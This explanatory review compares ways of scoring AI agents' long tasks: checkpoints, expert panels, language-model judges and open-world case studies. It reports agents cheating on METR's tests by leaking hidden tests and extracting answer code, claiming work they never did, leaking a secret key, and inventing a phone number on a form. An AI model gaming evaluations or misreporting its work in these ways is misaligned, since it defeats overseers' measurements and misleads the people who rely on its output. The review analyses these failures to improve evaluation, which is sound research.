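*OSWorld 2.0* has no panel ratings for its computer tasks, but it scores every attempt both by whether the agent finished and by how many checkpoints it passed. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The scoring program checks them against the computer's final state in any order, which avoids much of the problem that Højmark and colleagues found with fixed sequences.

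The table shows results for agents that took one action at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming a finished task earns full credit.

| Model | Tasks finished | Average checkpoint score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
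| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished a third more tasks than Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that their nearly identical checkpoint scores don't show. The difference is only five tasks out of 108, so it could be luck. Checkpoint scores do show that even the weakest agents did about a fifth of the work on the tasks they left unfinished, which completion rates don't measure.

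Neither column shows how much work was left. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim, and an email that arrives while it is working changes what the claim should contain. An agent that never reads the email could still pass most of the checkpoints. Its score could be the same whether a person then had to correct one figure or redo the whole claim.

Checkpoints can also miss harm. In one attempt, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed but included a secret access key that it should have removed. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of disk space left filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio files. The team wrote separate checks for such side effects on some tasks. An experienced developer would probably notice the leaked key without a special check, but could report it only if the rating instructions allowed it.

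### What checks and experts each do better

Checks are cheap to run, repeatable and open to inspection. Anyone who disagrees with one can read the code, fix the faulty line and rescore all the old attempts. Nobody can rerun a panel this way. If two raters gave an attempt a 6, an outsider can read their reasons but can't find out what score they would have given a slightly different attempt.

Scoring by program can also make comparisons between agents more accurate, because it makes it practical to add tasks and runs, which usually helps more than adding raters. *OSWorld 2.0* reports results for nine combinations of model and settings on 108 tasks, or 972 attempts if each agent tried each task once. If three raters each spent 17 minutes on every attempt, the time that evaluators took to compare freelance projects, they would need a total of over 800 hours. Attempts with hundreds of steps would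 probably take longer to rate.

Good checks need a lot of expert work before anyone runs them. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people completed each task to see whether the instructions and checkpoints made sense. The team then read agents' attempts to look for undeserved credit and undeserved failure. For example, one task asks for the shortest walking route, but a check of only the stops along the way would also give credit for a driving route. Undeserved failures came from harmless differences in formatting. Checkpoints judged by language models account for 11.5% of the total score.

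Experts are better placed than tests or milestone checks to recognise and credit a working approach that nobody foresaw. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. It is less clear how often this matters. In METR's study, every attempt that failed the tests was faulty, and Højmark and colleagues measured the drawbacks of fixed milestones without asking experts to rate anything.

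There is better evidence that reviewers notice unusable work. METR's reviewers found serious defects in all four attempts that had passed the tests. But they had a list of five defects to look for, and a panel that gives only one overall score might have missed some of the defects they found.

A sensible compromise is to run checks on every attempt and have a panel read a sample. Half of the sample could be random, so the panel can estimate how often the checks are wrong. The other half could be attempts near the pass mark, where an error in a check is most likely to change the result. When the panel and a check disagree, someone should find out which is wrong, because an expert may have missed a file.

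### Cheating and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

The people who design an automatic score have to decide how to count cheating, as well as choose milestones and weights. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an agent completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

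| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same agent. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR instead judged the model's abilities from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication,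 but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates an agent that could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the agent never did. A panel that scored only the honest work could avoid both errors, but the experts would have to read every flagged attempt and might disagree about where the honest work ended. Their scores also couldn't be used directly to calculate a time horizon, which is based on passes and failures.

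METR has used different rules for different purposes. Its 2025 software study excluded attempts in which the agent found the human developer's solution online, whereas its standard method for time horizons counts cheating as failure. Either rule is defensible. An evaluator should choose one before seeing any scores and also publish the results under the others, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that readers can see how much the rule affects the score.

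## Expert ratings compared with language-model judges

Few evaluators can pay experts to read every attempt that tests and milestone checks can't grade conclusively. A language-model judge can grade an attempt against a rubric for far less money, often less than $100. Whether it can replace the experts depends on how often its verdicts match theirs, and on whether the experts agree with one another enough for a match to be meaningful.

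### How a judge marks an attempt

A language-model judge gives a verdict on each criterion of the rubric, and the evaluator's software combines the verdicts into a score. To check the judge, experts mark some of the same attempts against the same rubric, and the evaluator counts how often their verdicts match the judge's. This tests whether the judge applies the rubric as an expert would, but not whether the rubric covers what an expert cares about, so some studies also ask experts for their own opinion of the attempt.

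For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a language-model judge because marking by hand took too long. Agents had to repeat the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch without looking at the authors' code. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria, or about 416 per paper. The team kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, marking one attempt would take 104 hours, though in practice it took experts tens of hours.

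Each rubric is a tree. The root is the whole replication, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are pass/fail criteria. The judge marks only the leaves. Every other node gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, so the whole replication can receive partial credit.

Suppose a paper's main experiment has a weight of 3 and its comparison with an older method has a weight of 1. The main experiment has two leaves, correct code (weight 1) and matching results (weight 2), and the comparison has one leaf. An agent writes correct code for the main experiment but gets the wrong results, and it completes the comparison.

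- main experiment = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 3 = 0.33
- whole attempt = (3 × 0.33 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.50

The agent met two of the three criteria but gets only half the marks, because the missing results are worth the other half.

The leaves of the rubric cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. An agent whose program crashes can still earn credit for the code. The team reran each agent's code on a fresh machine so the judge could tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in. Another version of the test marks only the code, which cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to $10. But for one agent, based on OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code-only test is a poor substitute for the full one.

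To choose a judge model, Starace and colleagues created JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers with human marks for every leaf. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are right) and recall (the share of the true passes that the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge model | F1 | Cost per attempt |
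|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge, which got about one verdict in six wrong. JudgeEval's replications came from new code or from altered copies of the original papers' code, so they may lack some of the mistakes and false claims that agents produce. The team calls for tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

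All these figures, like the agents' scores, date from early 2025. The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with or working towards a PhD in machine learning averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Neither the agents' scores nor the judges' error rates apply to current models, but later tests still use rubrics of this kind.

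### Near-perfect agreement about facts

By 2026, a language-model judge could do much better on some professional work. *MKA*, from Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks, such as writing property appraisals and preparing financial projections, with an average of 71 marking criteria per task. For 50 of the tasks, three experts separately marked one model's work without knowing which model had produced it. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, marked the same work three times.

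Two experts agreed on 99.8% of criteria, and an expert and the language-model judge agreed on 96.2%. Agreement by chance would be about 58%, and kappa between the judge and the experts is 0.91. If the experts' majority verdict is always right, the judge was wrong on 3.8% of criteria.

The experts agreed because the criteria left them little to decide. Each criterion states the value, tolerance or property to look for, so a rater checks for it instead of judging how good the work is. A specialist had already made the difficult judgments while preparing each task and its rubric, which took three to eight hours. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria and dropped some that were easy to pass, so agreement could differ on minor points of formatting.

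The judge was too lenient more often than too strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. If those rates applied to every attempt, the judge would inflate the scores of the weakest attempts most, because they have more unmet criteria to pass by mistake. An attempt that met 10% of its criteria would score about 16% on average, while one that met 90% would score about 89%.

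### Why a total can be right when its parts are wrong

In *MKA*, the judge's scores for whole tasks had a correlation of 0.966 with the experts'. A correlation this high is easier to reach than it looks, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in a total, and the remaining error is small compared with the differences between good and bad attempts.

Suppose each attempt has 71 equally weighted criteria, and the attempts' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge that gets 3.8% of verdicts wrong at random would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the true scores. A judge that gets 17% wrong, as o3-mini did on JudgeEval, would have a correlation of about 0.95. The published correlation of 0.966 is a little lower than 0.99, perhaps because the study used fewer criteria per task or because the judge's errors cluster in certain attempts.

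Individual verdicts matter more when someone needs to know whether a job is finished. If a judge wrongly fails 2.1% of the criteria that were met, flawless work graded on 71 criteria has only a 22% chance of full marks. This is one reason *MKA* reports weighted averages instead of the share of tasks on which an agent met every criterion. A client who needs to know whether the totals in a tax return are correct can't use an average, so a person should check that verdict.

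The correlation also compares different tasks, because the experts marked only one piece of work for each. It shows that the judge can distinguish a good answer to one task from a bad answer to another. Ranking several agents on the same task is harder when their scores are close, and the four models in the main results scored between 69.3% and 73.3%. A slight bias in the judge toward one of them could change the order.

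The team chose a judge from outside Google so that it wouldn't favour Google's model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last, so they also saw no sign that the judge favoured it. That is weak evidence, because Astra might have scored even lower with a neutral judge. A better check would compare the judge's errors across models, using human marks for all of them.

### Does partial credit confuse judges?

PaperBench and *MKA* allow only a pass or a fail on each criterion. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried allowing partial credit and concluded that it did harm. They tested three commercial agents that search the web and write long reports, using 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. Judge models marked each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of nine experts.

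Agreement between the experts and the language-model judges was poor, with an F1 between 0.53 and 0.57 when averaged over the three categories. Sharma and colleagues then counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and F1 rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They infer that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell agents apart.

Much of that rise would have happened even if the middle category were no harder to judge than the others. Merging "partially" with "not" keeps every earlier match and adds every case where one rater chose "partially" and the other chose "not". A judge that guessed at random, but used each category as often as the experts did, would also score higher, with an average F1 of 0.50 for two categories compared with 0.33 for three. Averaged over all the judges and agents, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.73, which is an improvement from 32% to 46% of the distance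 between guessing and perfect agreement. The middle category does seem to be harder to judge, but this accounts for only part of the rise of almost 20 points.

The claim about telling agents apart is based on only three agents. They ranked in the same order with and without partial credit, and the gap between the best and the worst was 11 points with it and 13 without. But all three produced finished reports, and the differences between the two sets of scores imply that partial verdicts covered only about 12% to 16% of the weight. Unfinished attempts would have many more partial verdicts. Without partial credit, an agent that partly met all of its criteria would fall from 50% to zero and tie with an agent that had done nothing, so the floor effect would return.

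A better test would be to have experts rank whole reports and then see which set of machine scores came closer to their ranking. The team could also have used weighted kappa, which counts near misses as smaller errors. The tree in PaperBench suggests a practical compromise, which is to divide a vague criterion into several pass/fail ones. Each verdict stays simple, and adding them up gives partial credit.

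### Judges of scientific work

Agreement is much lower when experts rate research by their own standards. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to reproduce one figure from a published paper, with the original figure blanked out. Many of the original experiments were too large to run in an hour, so the agent often had to design a smaller one that still tested the paper's claim. Raters then had to decide whether the smaller experiment was a fair test.

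The judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, had ten minutes to examine the files and could rerun the code. It scored five aspects of each attempt from 0 to 1, including support for the paper's claim and scientific honesty, using a rubric that another language model had written for that task. Twenty PhD holders and PhD students ranked some of the same attempts by their own judgment.

The study measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a random pair of attempts in the same order with probability (1 + τ) / 2.

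| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| A judge with one general prompt and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

Falck and colleagues say that the judge reliably captures human taste. These results don't support such a strong claim, because a coin toss would put 50% of pairs in the same order. However, the team deliberately picked tasks on which its two judges disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

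Disagreement among the experts explains only part of the low figure. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which gives 0.19 / √(0.66 × 0.30) = 0.43. This formula is for ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for τ, but the result suggests that the judge's and the experts' ratings reflect different criteria.

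In a second comparison, experts reviewed 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred the team's own agent, Faraday, to agents based on Claude and GPT-5.5. The experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 cases (71%), compared with about a third expected by chance. This is good evidence for the judge's clearest verdicts in Faraday's favour, but the study did not include cases where the judge clearly preferred a rival. The team had also trained Faraday on this judge's scores, so it may have learned both to do better research and to produce what the judge scores highly. A judge that helped to train an agent shouldn't replace an expert panel when evaluators compare that agent with others.

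Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents a more open-ended task. Scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one or more of their own papers and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Nine agents then did the research and wrote 135 papers on 15 problems. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, marked each paper four times and took the majority verdict on each criterion.

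None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The judge found that 114 failed a check on honesty, usually because the text didn't match the code, the numbers didn't match the records, or the agent claimed work it had never done. Individual criteria gave more information about progress. Depending on the agent, papers met between 44% and 84% of the criteria for the research itself.

To test the judge, the team gave each original paper's author three anonymous AI-written follow-ups. The authors answered three questions about each follow-up, and the team split their answers into separate criticisms. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

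| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The judge reproduced every verdict on whether a paper had reached its goal but fewer than half of the criticisms of its quality. This gap is partly due to the rubric, which wasn't designed to measure quality in general. A panel that rated each paper as a whole would probably have taken those criticisms into account.

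Even the perfect result shows only that the authors stuck to their own standards, since they had set the goals themselves. Other experts might not share those standards. The method checks only whether the judge matched the authors' criticisms, so it can't show how often the judge found fault where the author saw none. A judge that failed everything would match every negative comment. The authors also didn't read any papers by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best results of any agent (11 of its 15 papers passed the honesty check) and was also the judge.

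Some studies have no expert labels. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents operate simulated laboratory instruments in 37 physics tasks, with 1,850 attempts in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reviewed the agent's code and the order of events in each attempt, then used that review to score the attempt from 0 to 4. Agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them.

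The team had a second judge model rescore 207 of the attempts, and it gave the same score to 163 of them (79%). Both judges came from OpenAI and relied on the same review of the code, so any mistake in that review would have affected both scores. Two fully separate judges might have agreed less. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a broad check against human experts to future work. Without that check, the low scores for analysis could partly reflect the judge's errors about the physics.

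### What makes a judge better

A more expensive judge isn't always better. On JudgeEval, o1 cost more than 12 times as much as o3-mini for almost the same F1. Judge models can also differ a lot in consistency. Lee and colleagues ran two judges four times each on the same 52 papers. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 87% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 58%.

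The wording of the criteria also has a large effect. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria raised F1 by 1 to 4 points, but having a language model expand them lowered it by 15 to 22 points. With two categories, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. If the experts had marked against the original wording, part of this drop arose because the judge was using different criteria. Language models can still be useful for first drafts of rubrics. For *Into the Unknown*, a language model drafted the rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 changes to the rubrics and task descriptions.

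Giving the judge a rubric for each task mostly makes its ratings more consistent. In the replication study, these rubrics raised agreement between two runs of the judge from 0.46 to 0.66, but agreement with experts only from 0.15 to 0.19. Averaging three runs with the rubrics removed as much random noise as averaging eight runs with the general prompt, but neither method corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time.

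The judge also has to be able to inspect the work properly. The judge in *MKA* can view pages as images to see charts, which plain text leaves out, and run code to read spreadsheet formulas, which images don't show. Some of its remaining errors came from interactive pages, where it read the code without trying the page out.

### Having experts check the judge

Experts can correct a language-model judge's average without reading every attempt. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 attempts by one agent and the average is 62 out of 100. A panel then rates a random 100 of these attempts. The panel's average is 52, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 60. The judge's scores are therefore about 8 points too high, and subtracting 8 from 62 gives a corrected average of 54. The evaluator has to repeat this for each agent because the judge's error may differ between agents.

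The expert time saved depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the panel's. If the correlation is 0.9, combining the 100 panel ratings with the 1,000 machine scores can give an estimate as precise as one from about 370 panel ratings alone. If it is 0.5, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 130.

Having experts correct a judge's verdicts is quicker than having them grade from scratch, but they may approve the verdicts too easily. In the business-case benchmark, graders whose own scores differed widely accepted 96% of the automated scores after seeing them. An evaluator can test for this by reversing some verdicts known to be right and counting how many of the reversals the experts notice.

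For example, if experts catch 28 of 40 errors planted in the judge's verdicts, they notice about 70% of errors. If they also find 14 real errors, there are probably about 20 real errors in total. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so each planted error should come with a plausible reason, as a judge's own mistakes usually do. If the experts miss most of the planted errors, their approval of the other verdicts is weak evidence that those verdicts are correct.

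### When a judge can stand in for a panel

A language-model judge is safest to use where the criteria state facts that experts rarely dispute, as in *MKA*. It still needs testing on the kind of attempts it will score, including poor and unfinished ones, and on work from every agent being compared.

A language-model judge that is as good as one expert is not as good as a panel. In the earlier example with five attempts, one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.65, and the mean of three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.85. The square roots of these figures, 0.80 and 0.92, estimate the correlations between the scores and the attempts' true scores. A judge that agreed with each rater as well as the raters agreed with one another could replace one of them but not all three. GDPval's automated grader fell slightly short of that level of agreement.

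A judge can agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other, although studies often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling. In the same example, two raters would have a correlation of 0.65 with each other, while a judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of 0.80 with a single rater. A judge that matches the agreement between experts may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

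When experts agree as little as those in the replication study, their labels are too unreliable to show how good a judge is. Averaging labels from more experts would help if their differences were mostly noise. If the τ of 0.30 is treated as a reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that each attempt needs ten experts to reach a reliability of 0.8. Falck and colleagues paid each expert £150 per task ranked, so ten experts would cost £1,500 per task before bonuses. If the experts instead hold different views of what good research is, adding more experts will not produce a single right answer, and the evaluator should report how well the judge matches each view.

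None of these studies compared a judge with several experts who had separately rated, on one scale, how far the same attempts got. A judge that marks every criterion correctly could still give a poor estimate of the work left. The pilot proposed earlier could test this at little extra cost by running a judge on its 50 attempts.

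## Case studies of experts judging long, open-ended attempts

Tests, milestones and rubrics all require someone to decide in advance what an attempt should contain. When a task takes days and nobody has given it to an agent before, evaluators can't list everything that might go right or wrong, so some run one or two attempts and read the records closely.

### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues call such studies open-world evaluations and list five features. The agent works in a real setting with live services. The task would take a person days or weeks. The study includes only a few tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators rely mainly on reading the record of the agent's work instead of averaging scores. A study doesn't need all five features. In one of their examples, agents built a C compiler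 in a closed test environment for about $20,000.

The evaluators want to find out what agents can do at their best, so that others have some warning before the ability becomes common. They therefore allow help that most tests forbid.

Reactions to the compiler also show why raters need a written definition of progress. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than a standard compiler's. Enthusiasts were impressed compared with what earlier agents had managed, while critics judged it against what a competent engineer would build and were unimpressed.

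Close reading of transcripts can also show why an attempt failed. When the UK AI Security Institute examined its cybersecurity transcripts, it found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals. A pass rate or a panel that saw only the output would count these attempts as failures, but they are weak evidence of the model's ability. The institute concluded that its manual reading needed a stricter protocol to standardise what readers recorded and how they sampled transcripts.

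### An app in the App Store

The iPhone app with the broken sound switch came from the first of these evaluations by Kapoor and colleagues. They asked for a simple app because they mainly wanted to test whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, which involves certificates, forms and human reviewers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Setup took about eight hours of staff time, and the team held two rehearsals.

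The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had approved the app, so the total is a poor guide to what a second app would cost.

People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or the test setup made four of these necessary. For example, Apple stops software from approving a two-factor login, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was avoidable, because the team had already given the agent the login details it couldn't find. Kapoor and colleagues report that after a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored key that let it carry on without logging in.

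This distinction improves on scoring only the work done before the first intervention, which would penalise an agent for a login that Apple reserves for people. However, the evaluators have to decide which interventions were avoidable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call.

A pass mark would have missed two things in the logs. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the team, and nobody noticed until a later reading. This may partly be a product of the test, since the team had told the agent that it would be judged on unnecessary requests for help. Without being prompted, the agent also cut the cost of waiting from $35 an hour to $3 by delegating the checks and keeping shorter notes.

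Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't show how the agent would respond to criticism, but a later study by many of the same researchers did.

### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations". An agent works on the central question of an unpublished research paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

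The team used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The goal of the other was an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without access to the right answers.

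Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, and had $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for renting processors and full access to the web. The team extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted drafts that scored below the standard for acceptance in the agents' own reviews. The team also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked both agents to make their papers more readable.

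The authors graded the papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its traits. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which may be circular. Viet Nguyen objected that the agent in the alarm study had tried a few warning signals without success and then concluded that none could work.

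Kirgis and colleagues publish one review form per paper, drafted by its lead author, with one set of scores, so these are not panel ratings. Their note on contributions lists two reviewing authors for each paper: Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris for personality traits, and Nguyen and Stephan Rabanser for the alarm. It gives no separate scores from the second author in either pair, so nobody can calculate how well the two agreed. A confidence of 5 shows how sure the grader was, not whether another expert would have given the same score.

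Different people also graded the two papers, so the gap between 2 and 1 could come from a stricter grader as easily as from a worse paper.

### Finished engineering and rejected research

The agents completed all the engineering, even though their overall scores were only 2 and 1. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and by how smoothly the experiments ran, and they found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. In the personality study, the agent trained a model on the style of harmful answers, and the model did not start to behave harmfully in general, a result that Africa thought significant.

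The separate ratings show some of this unevenness. The personality paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but only 1 for clarity, a difference the overall score doesn't show. But none of the four criteria on the conference form covers engineering, which is what the agents did best. The evaluators learned about the engineering from the logs and the authors' comments.

A form for rating long research attempts should therefore score the engineering, the choice of evidence and the answer to the question separately. Otherwise, an agent with a good idea and broken code could get the same score of 2 as an agent with working code and no idea, even though they leave very different work for the person who takes over. The form should also have raters estimate how much work is left. Someone continuing the alarm project could reuse the experiment code and the list of failed signals, but would still need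 to find a method that worked.

### How the agents failed

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs, according to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study. Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what publishable research requires | Both agents relied on hand-picked or artificial data. Their own reviews mostly said "weak reject" about papers that the authors rejected outright. |
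| Uncreative responses to problems | Over some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents met serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. |
| Failure to start again after a dead end | The agent in the alarm study discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It had over 100 hours left but never changed direction again. |
| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents spent less than half of their model credit, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. |
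| Drift from instructions | The agent in the personality study planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. |

The hours, dollars and page counts are firmer evidence than the labels, because the study's coauthors disagree about whether the same behaviour shows a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to abandon an early belief. The task may also have encouraged some of this behaviour, since the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed.

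A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper raised many of the authors' objections, including that the traits were hand-picked. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. The authors' main contribution was to show which faults mattered most.

Another AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts of these papers, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on AI reviewers alone. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated agents' papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard. Nobody had checked these reviewers' verdicts against human decisions.

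To see whether the failures came from one model or its software, the team repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It misjudged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found real data in which conditions had changed over time, whereas the first agent mostly relied on artificial changes. The study reports no author scores for this run, so the finding that the failures recurred depends on the evaluators' own reading.

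### Are the original authors fair graders?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues accept that either fact could have biased the grades, but they reply that both papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge the released material. However, the human paper on the alarm was still unpublished when the study came out, so the team withheld the agent's version and its detailed logs, and outsiders could check only the personality paper.

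Some evidence suggests that the authors had their own solutions in mind when grading. In a side comment on his form, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and noted that he wouldn't put this in a real review. He might have said the same about an agent that reached a good answer another way. The bias could also help an agent, because graders may overrate early ideas that resemble their own.

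Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though. Anyone can check that the papers were too long and that the personality paper had no charts of its results in the main text. The reviewing agent also found many of the same faults without seeing the human papers. Its verdicts were milder, so bias may still have lowered the scores somewhat.

The graders' independence is also a concern, because all four reviewing authors coauthored the evaluation and Rabanser belonged to the core team that ran it. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disclosed this and recruited collaborators with other views. Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team next time.

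Blind conference review would hide who wrote the paper, but it was highly inconsistent in NeurIPS's experiments. *Into the Unknown* also had scientists judge follow-ups to their own papers, so it doesn't solve the problem either. A better panel might have one original author and two outside specialists, all scoring separately. The outsiders would read the agent's paper among human drafts without being told which was which. They might still recognize the agent's prose, and each grader might need days per paper.

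### What one or two attempts can establish

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, even with perfect grading. If they were a random sample of suitable questions, two rejections would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, the App Store trial's one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%.

Such case studies can't rank agents either. Kapoor and colleagues warn that one agent's results may vary more between runs than results vary between agents. The shadow evaluations scored only one run on each question, so they can't show whether a result reflects the agent's ability or chance.

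One case is enough, however, to disprove a claim that no agent can do something. The App Store trial showed that an agent can publish an app with little human help, and the research runs showed that agents can carry out long experiments. A case can also show how an attempt failed, as long as the logs record what the agent did and when. The failures in the shadow evaluations are unlikely to be a one-time accident, because similar ones appeared in two pilot runs, the two graded runs and the repeat with another model. But all five runs used the same two questions, so other kinds of research might produce different failures.

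### Predictions made in advance

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators, nearly all of them coauthors of the study, predicted how the agents would do. The table compares some of their predictions with what happened.

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rate the paper at least a weak accept | Median probability of 30% | Neither paper |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
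| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no significant case |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers were too long |

The predictions make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious, because individual estimates of the chance of acceptance ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The engineering was the main surprise, since most of the group had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

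Two rejections are too few to show whether 30% was a good estimate. If that were the true chance of acceptance, the authors would still reject both papers about half the time (0.7² = 49%). A forecast of 10% fits the result better (0.9² = 81%), but neither figure can be ruled out. Another prediction was too vague to settle. The group gave a median probability of 60% that an agent would either answer its question in a new and defensible way or impress the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. The authors liked some of the agents' work but thought the questions remained unanswered, so both sides could claim to be right.

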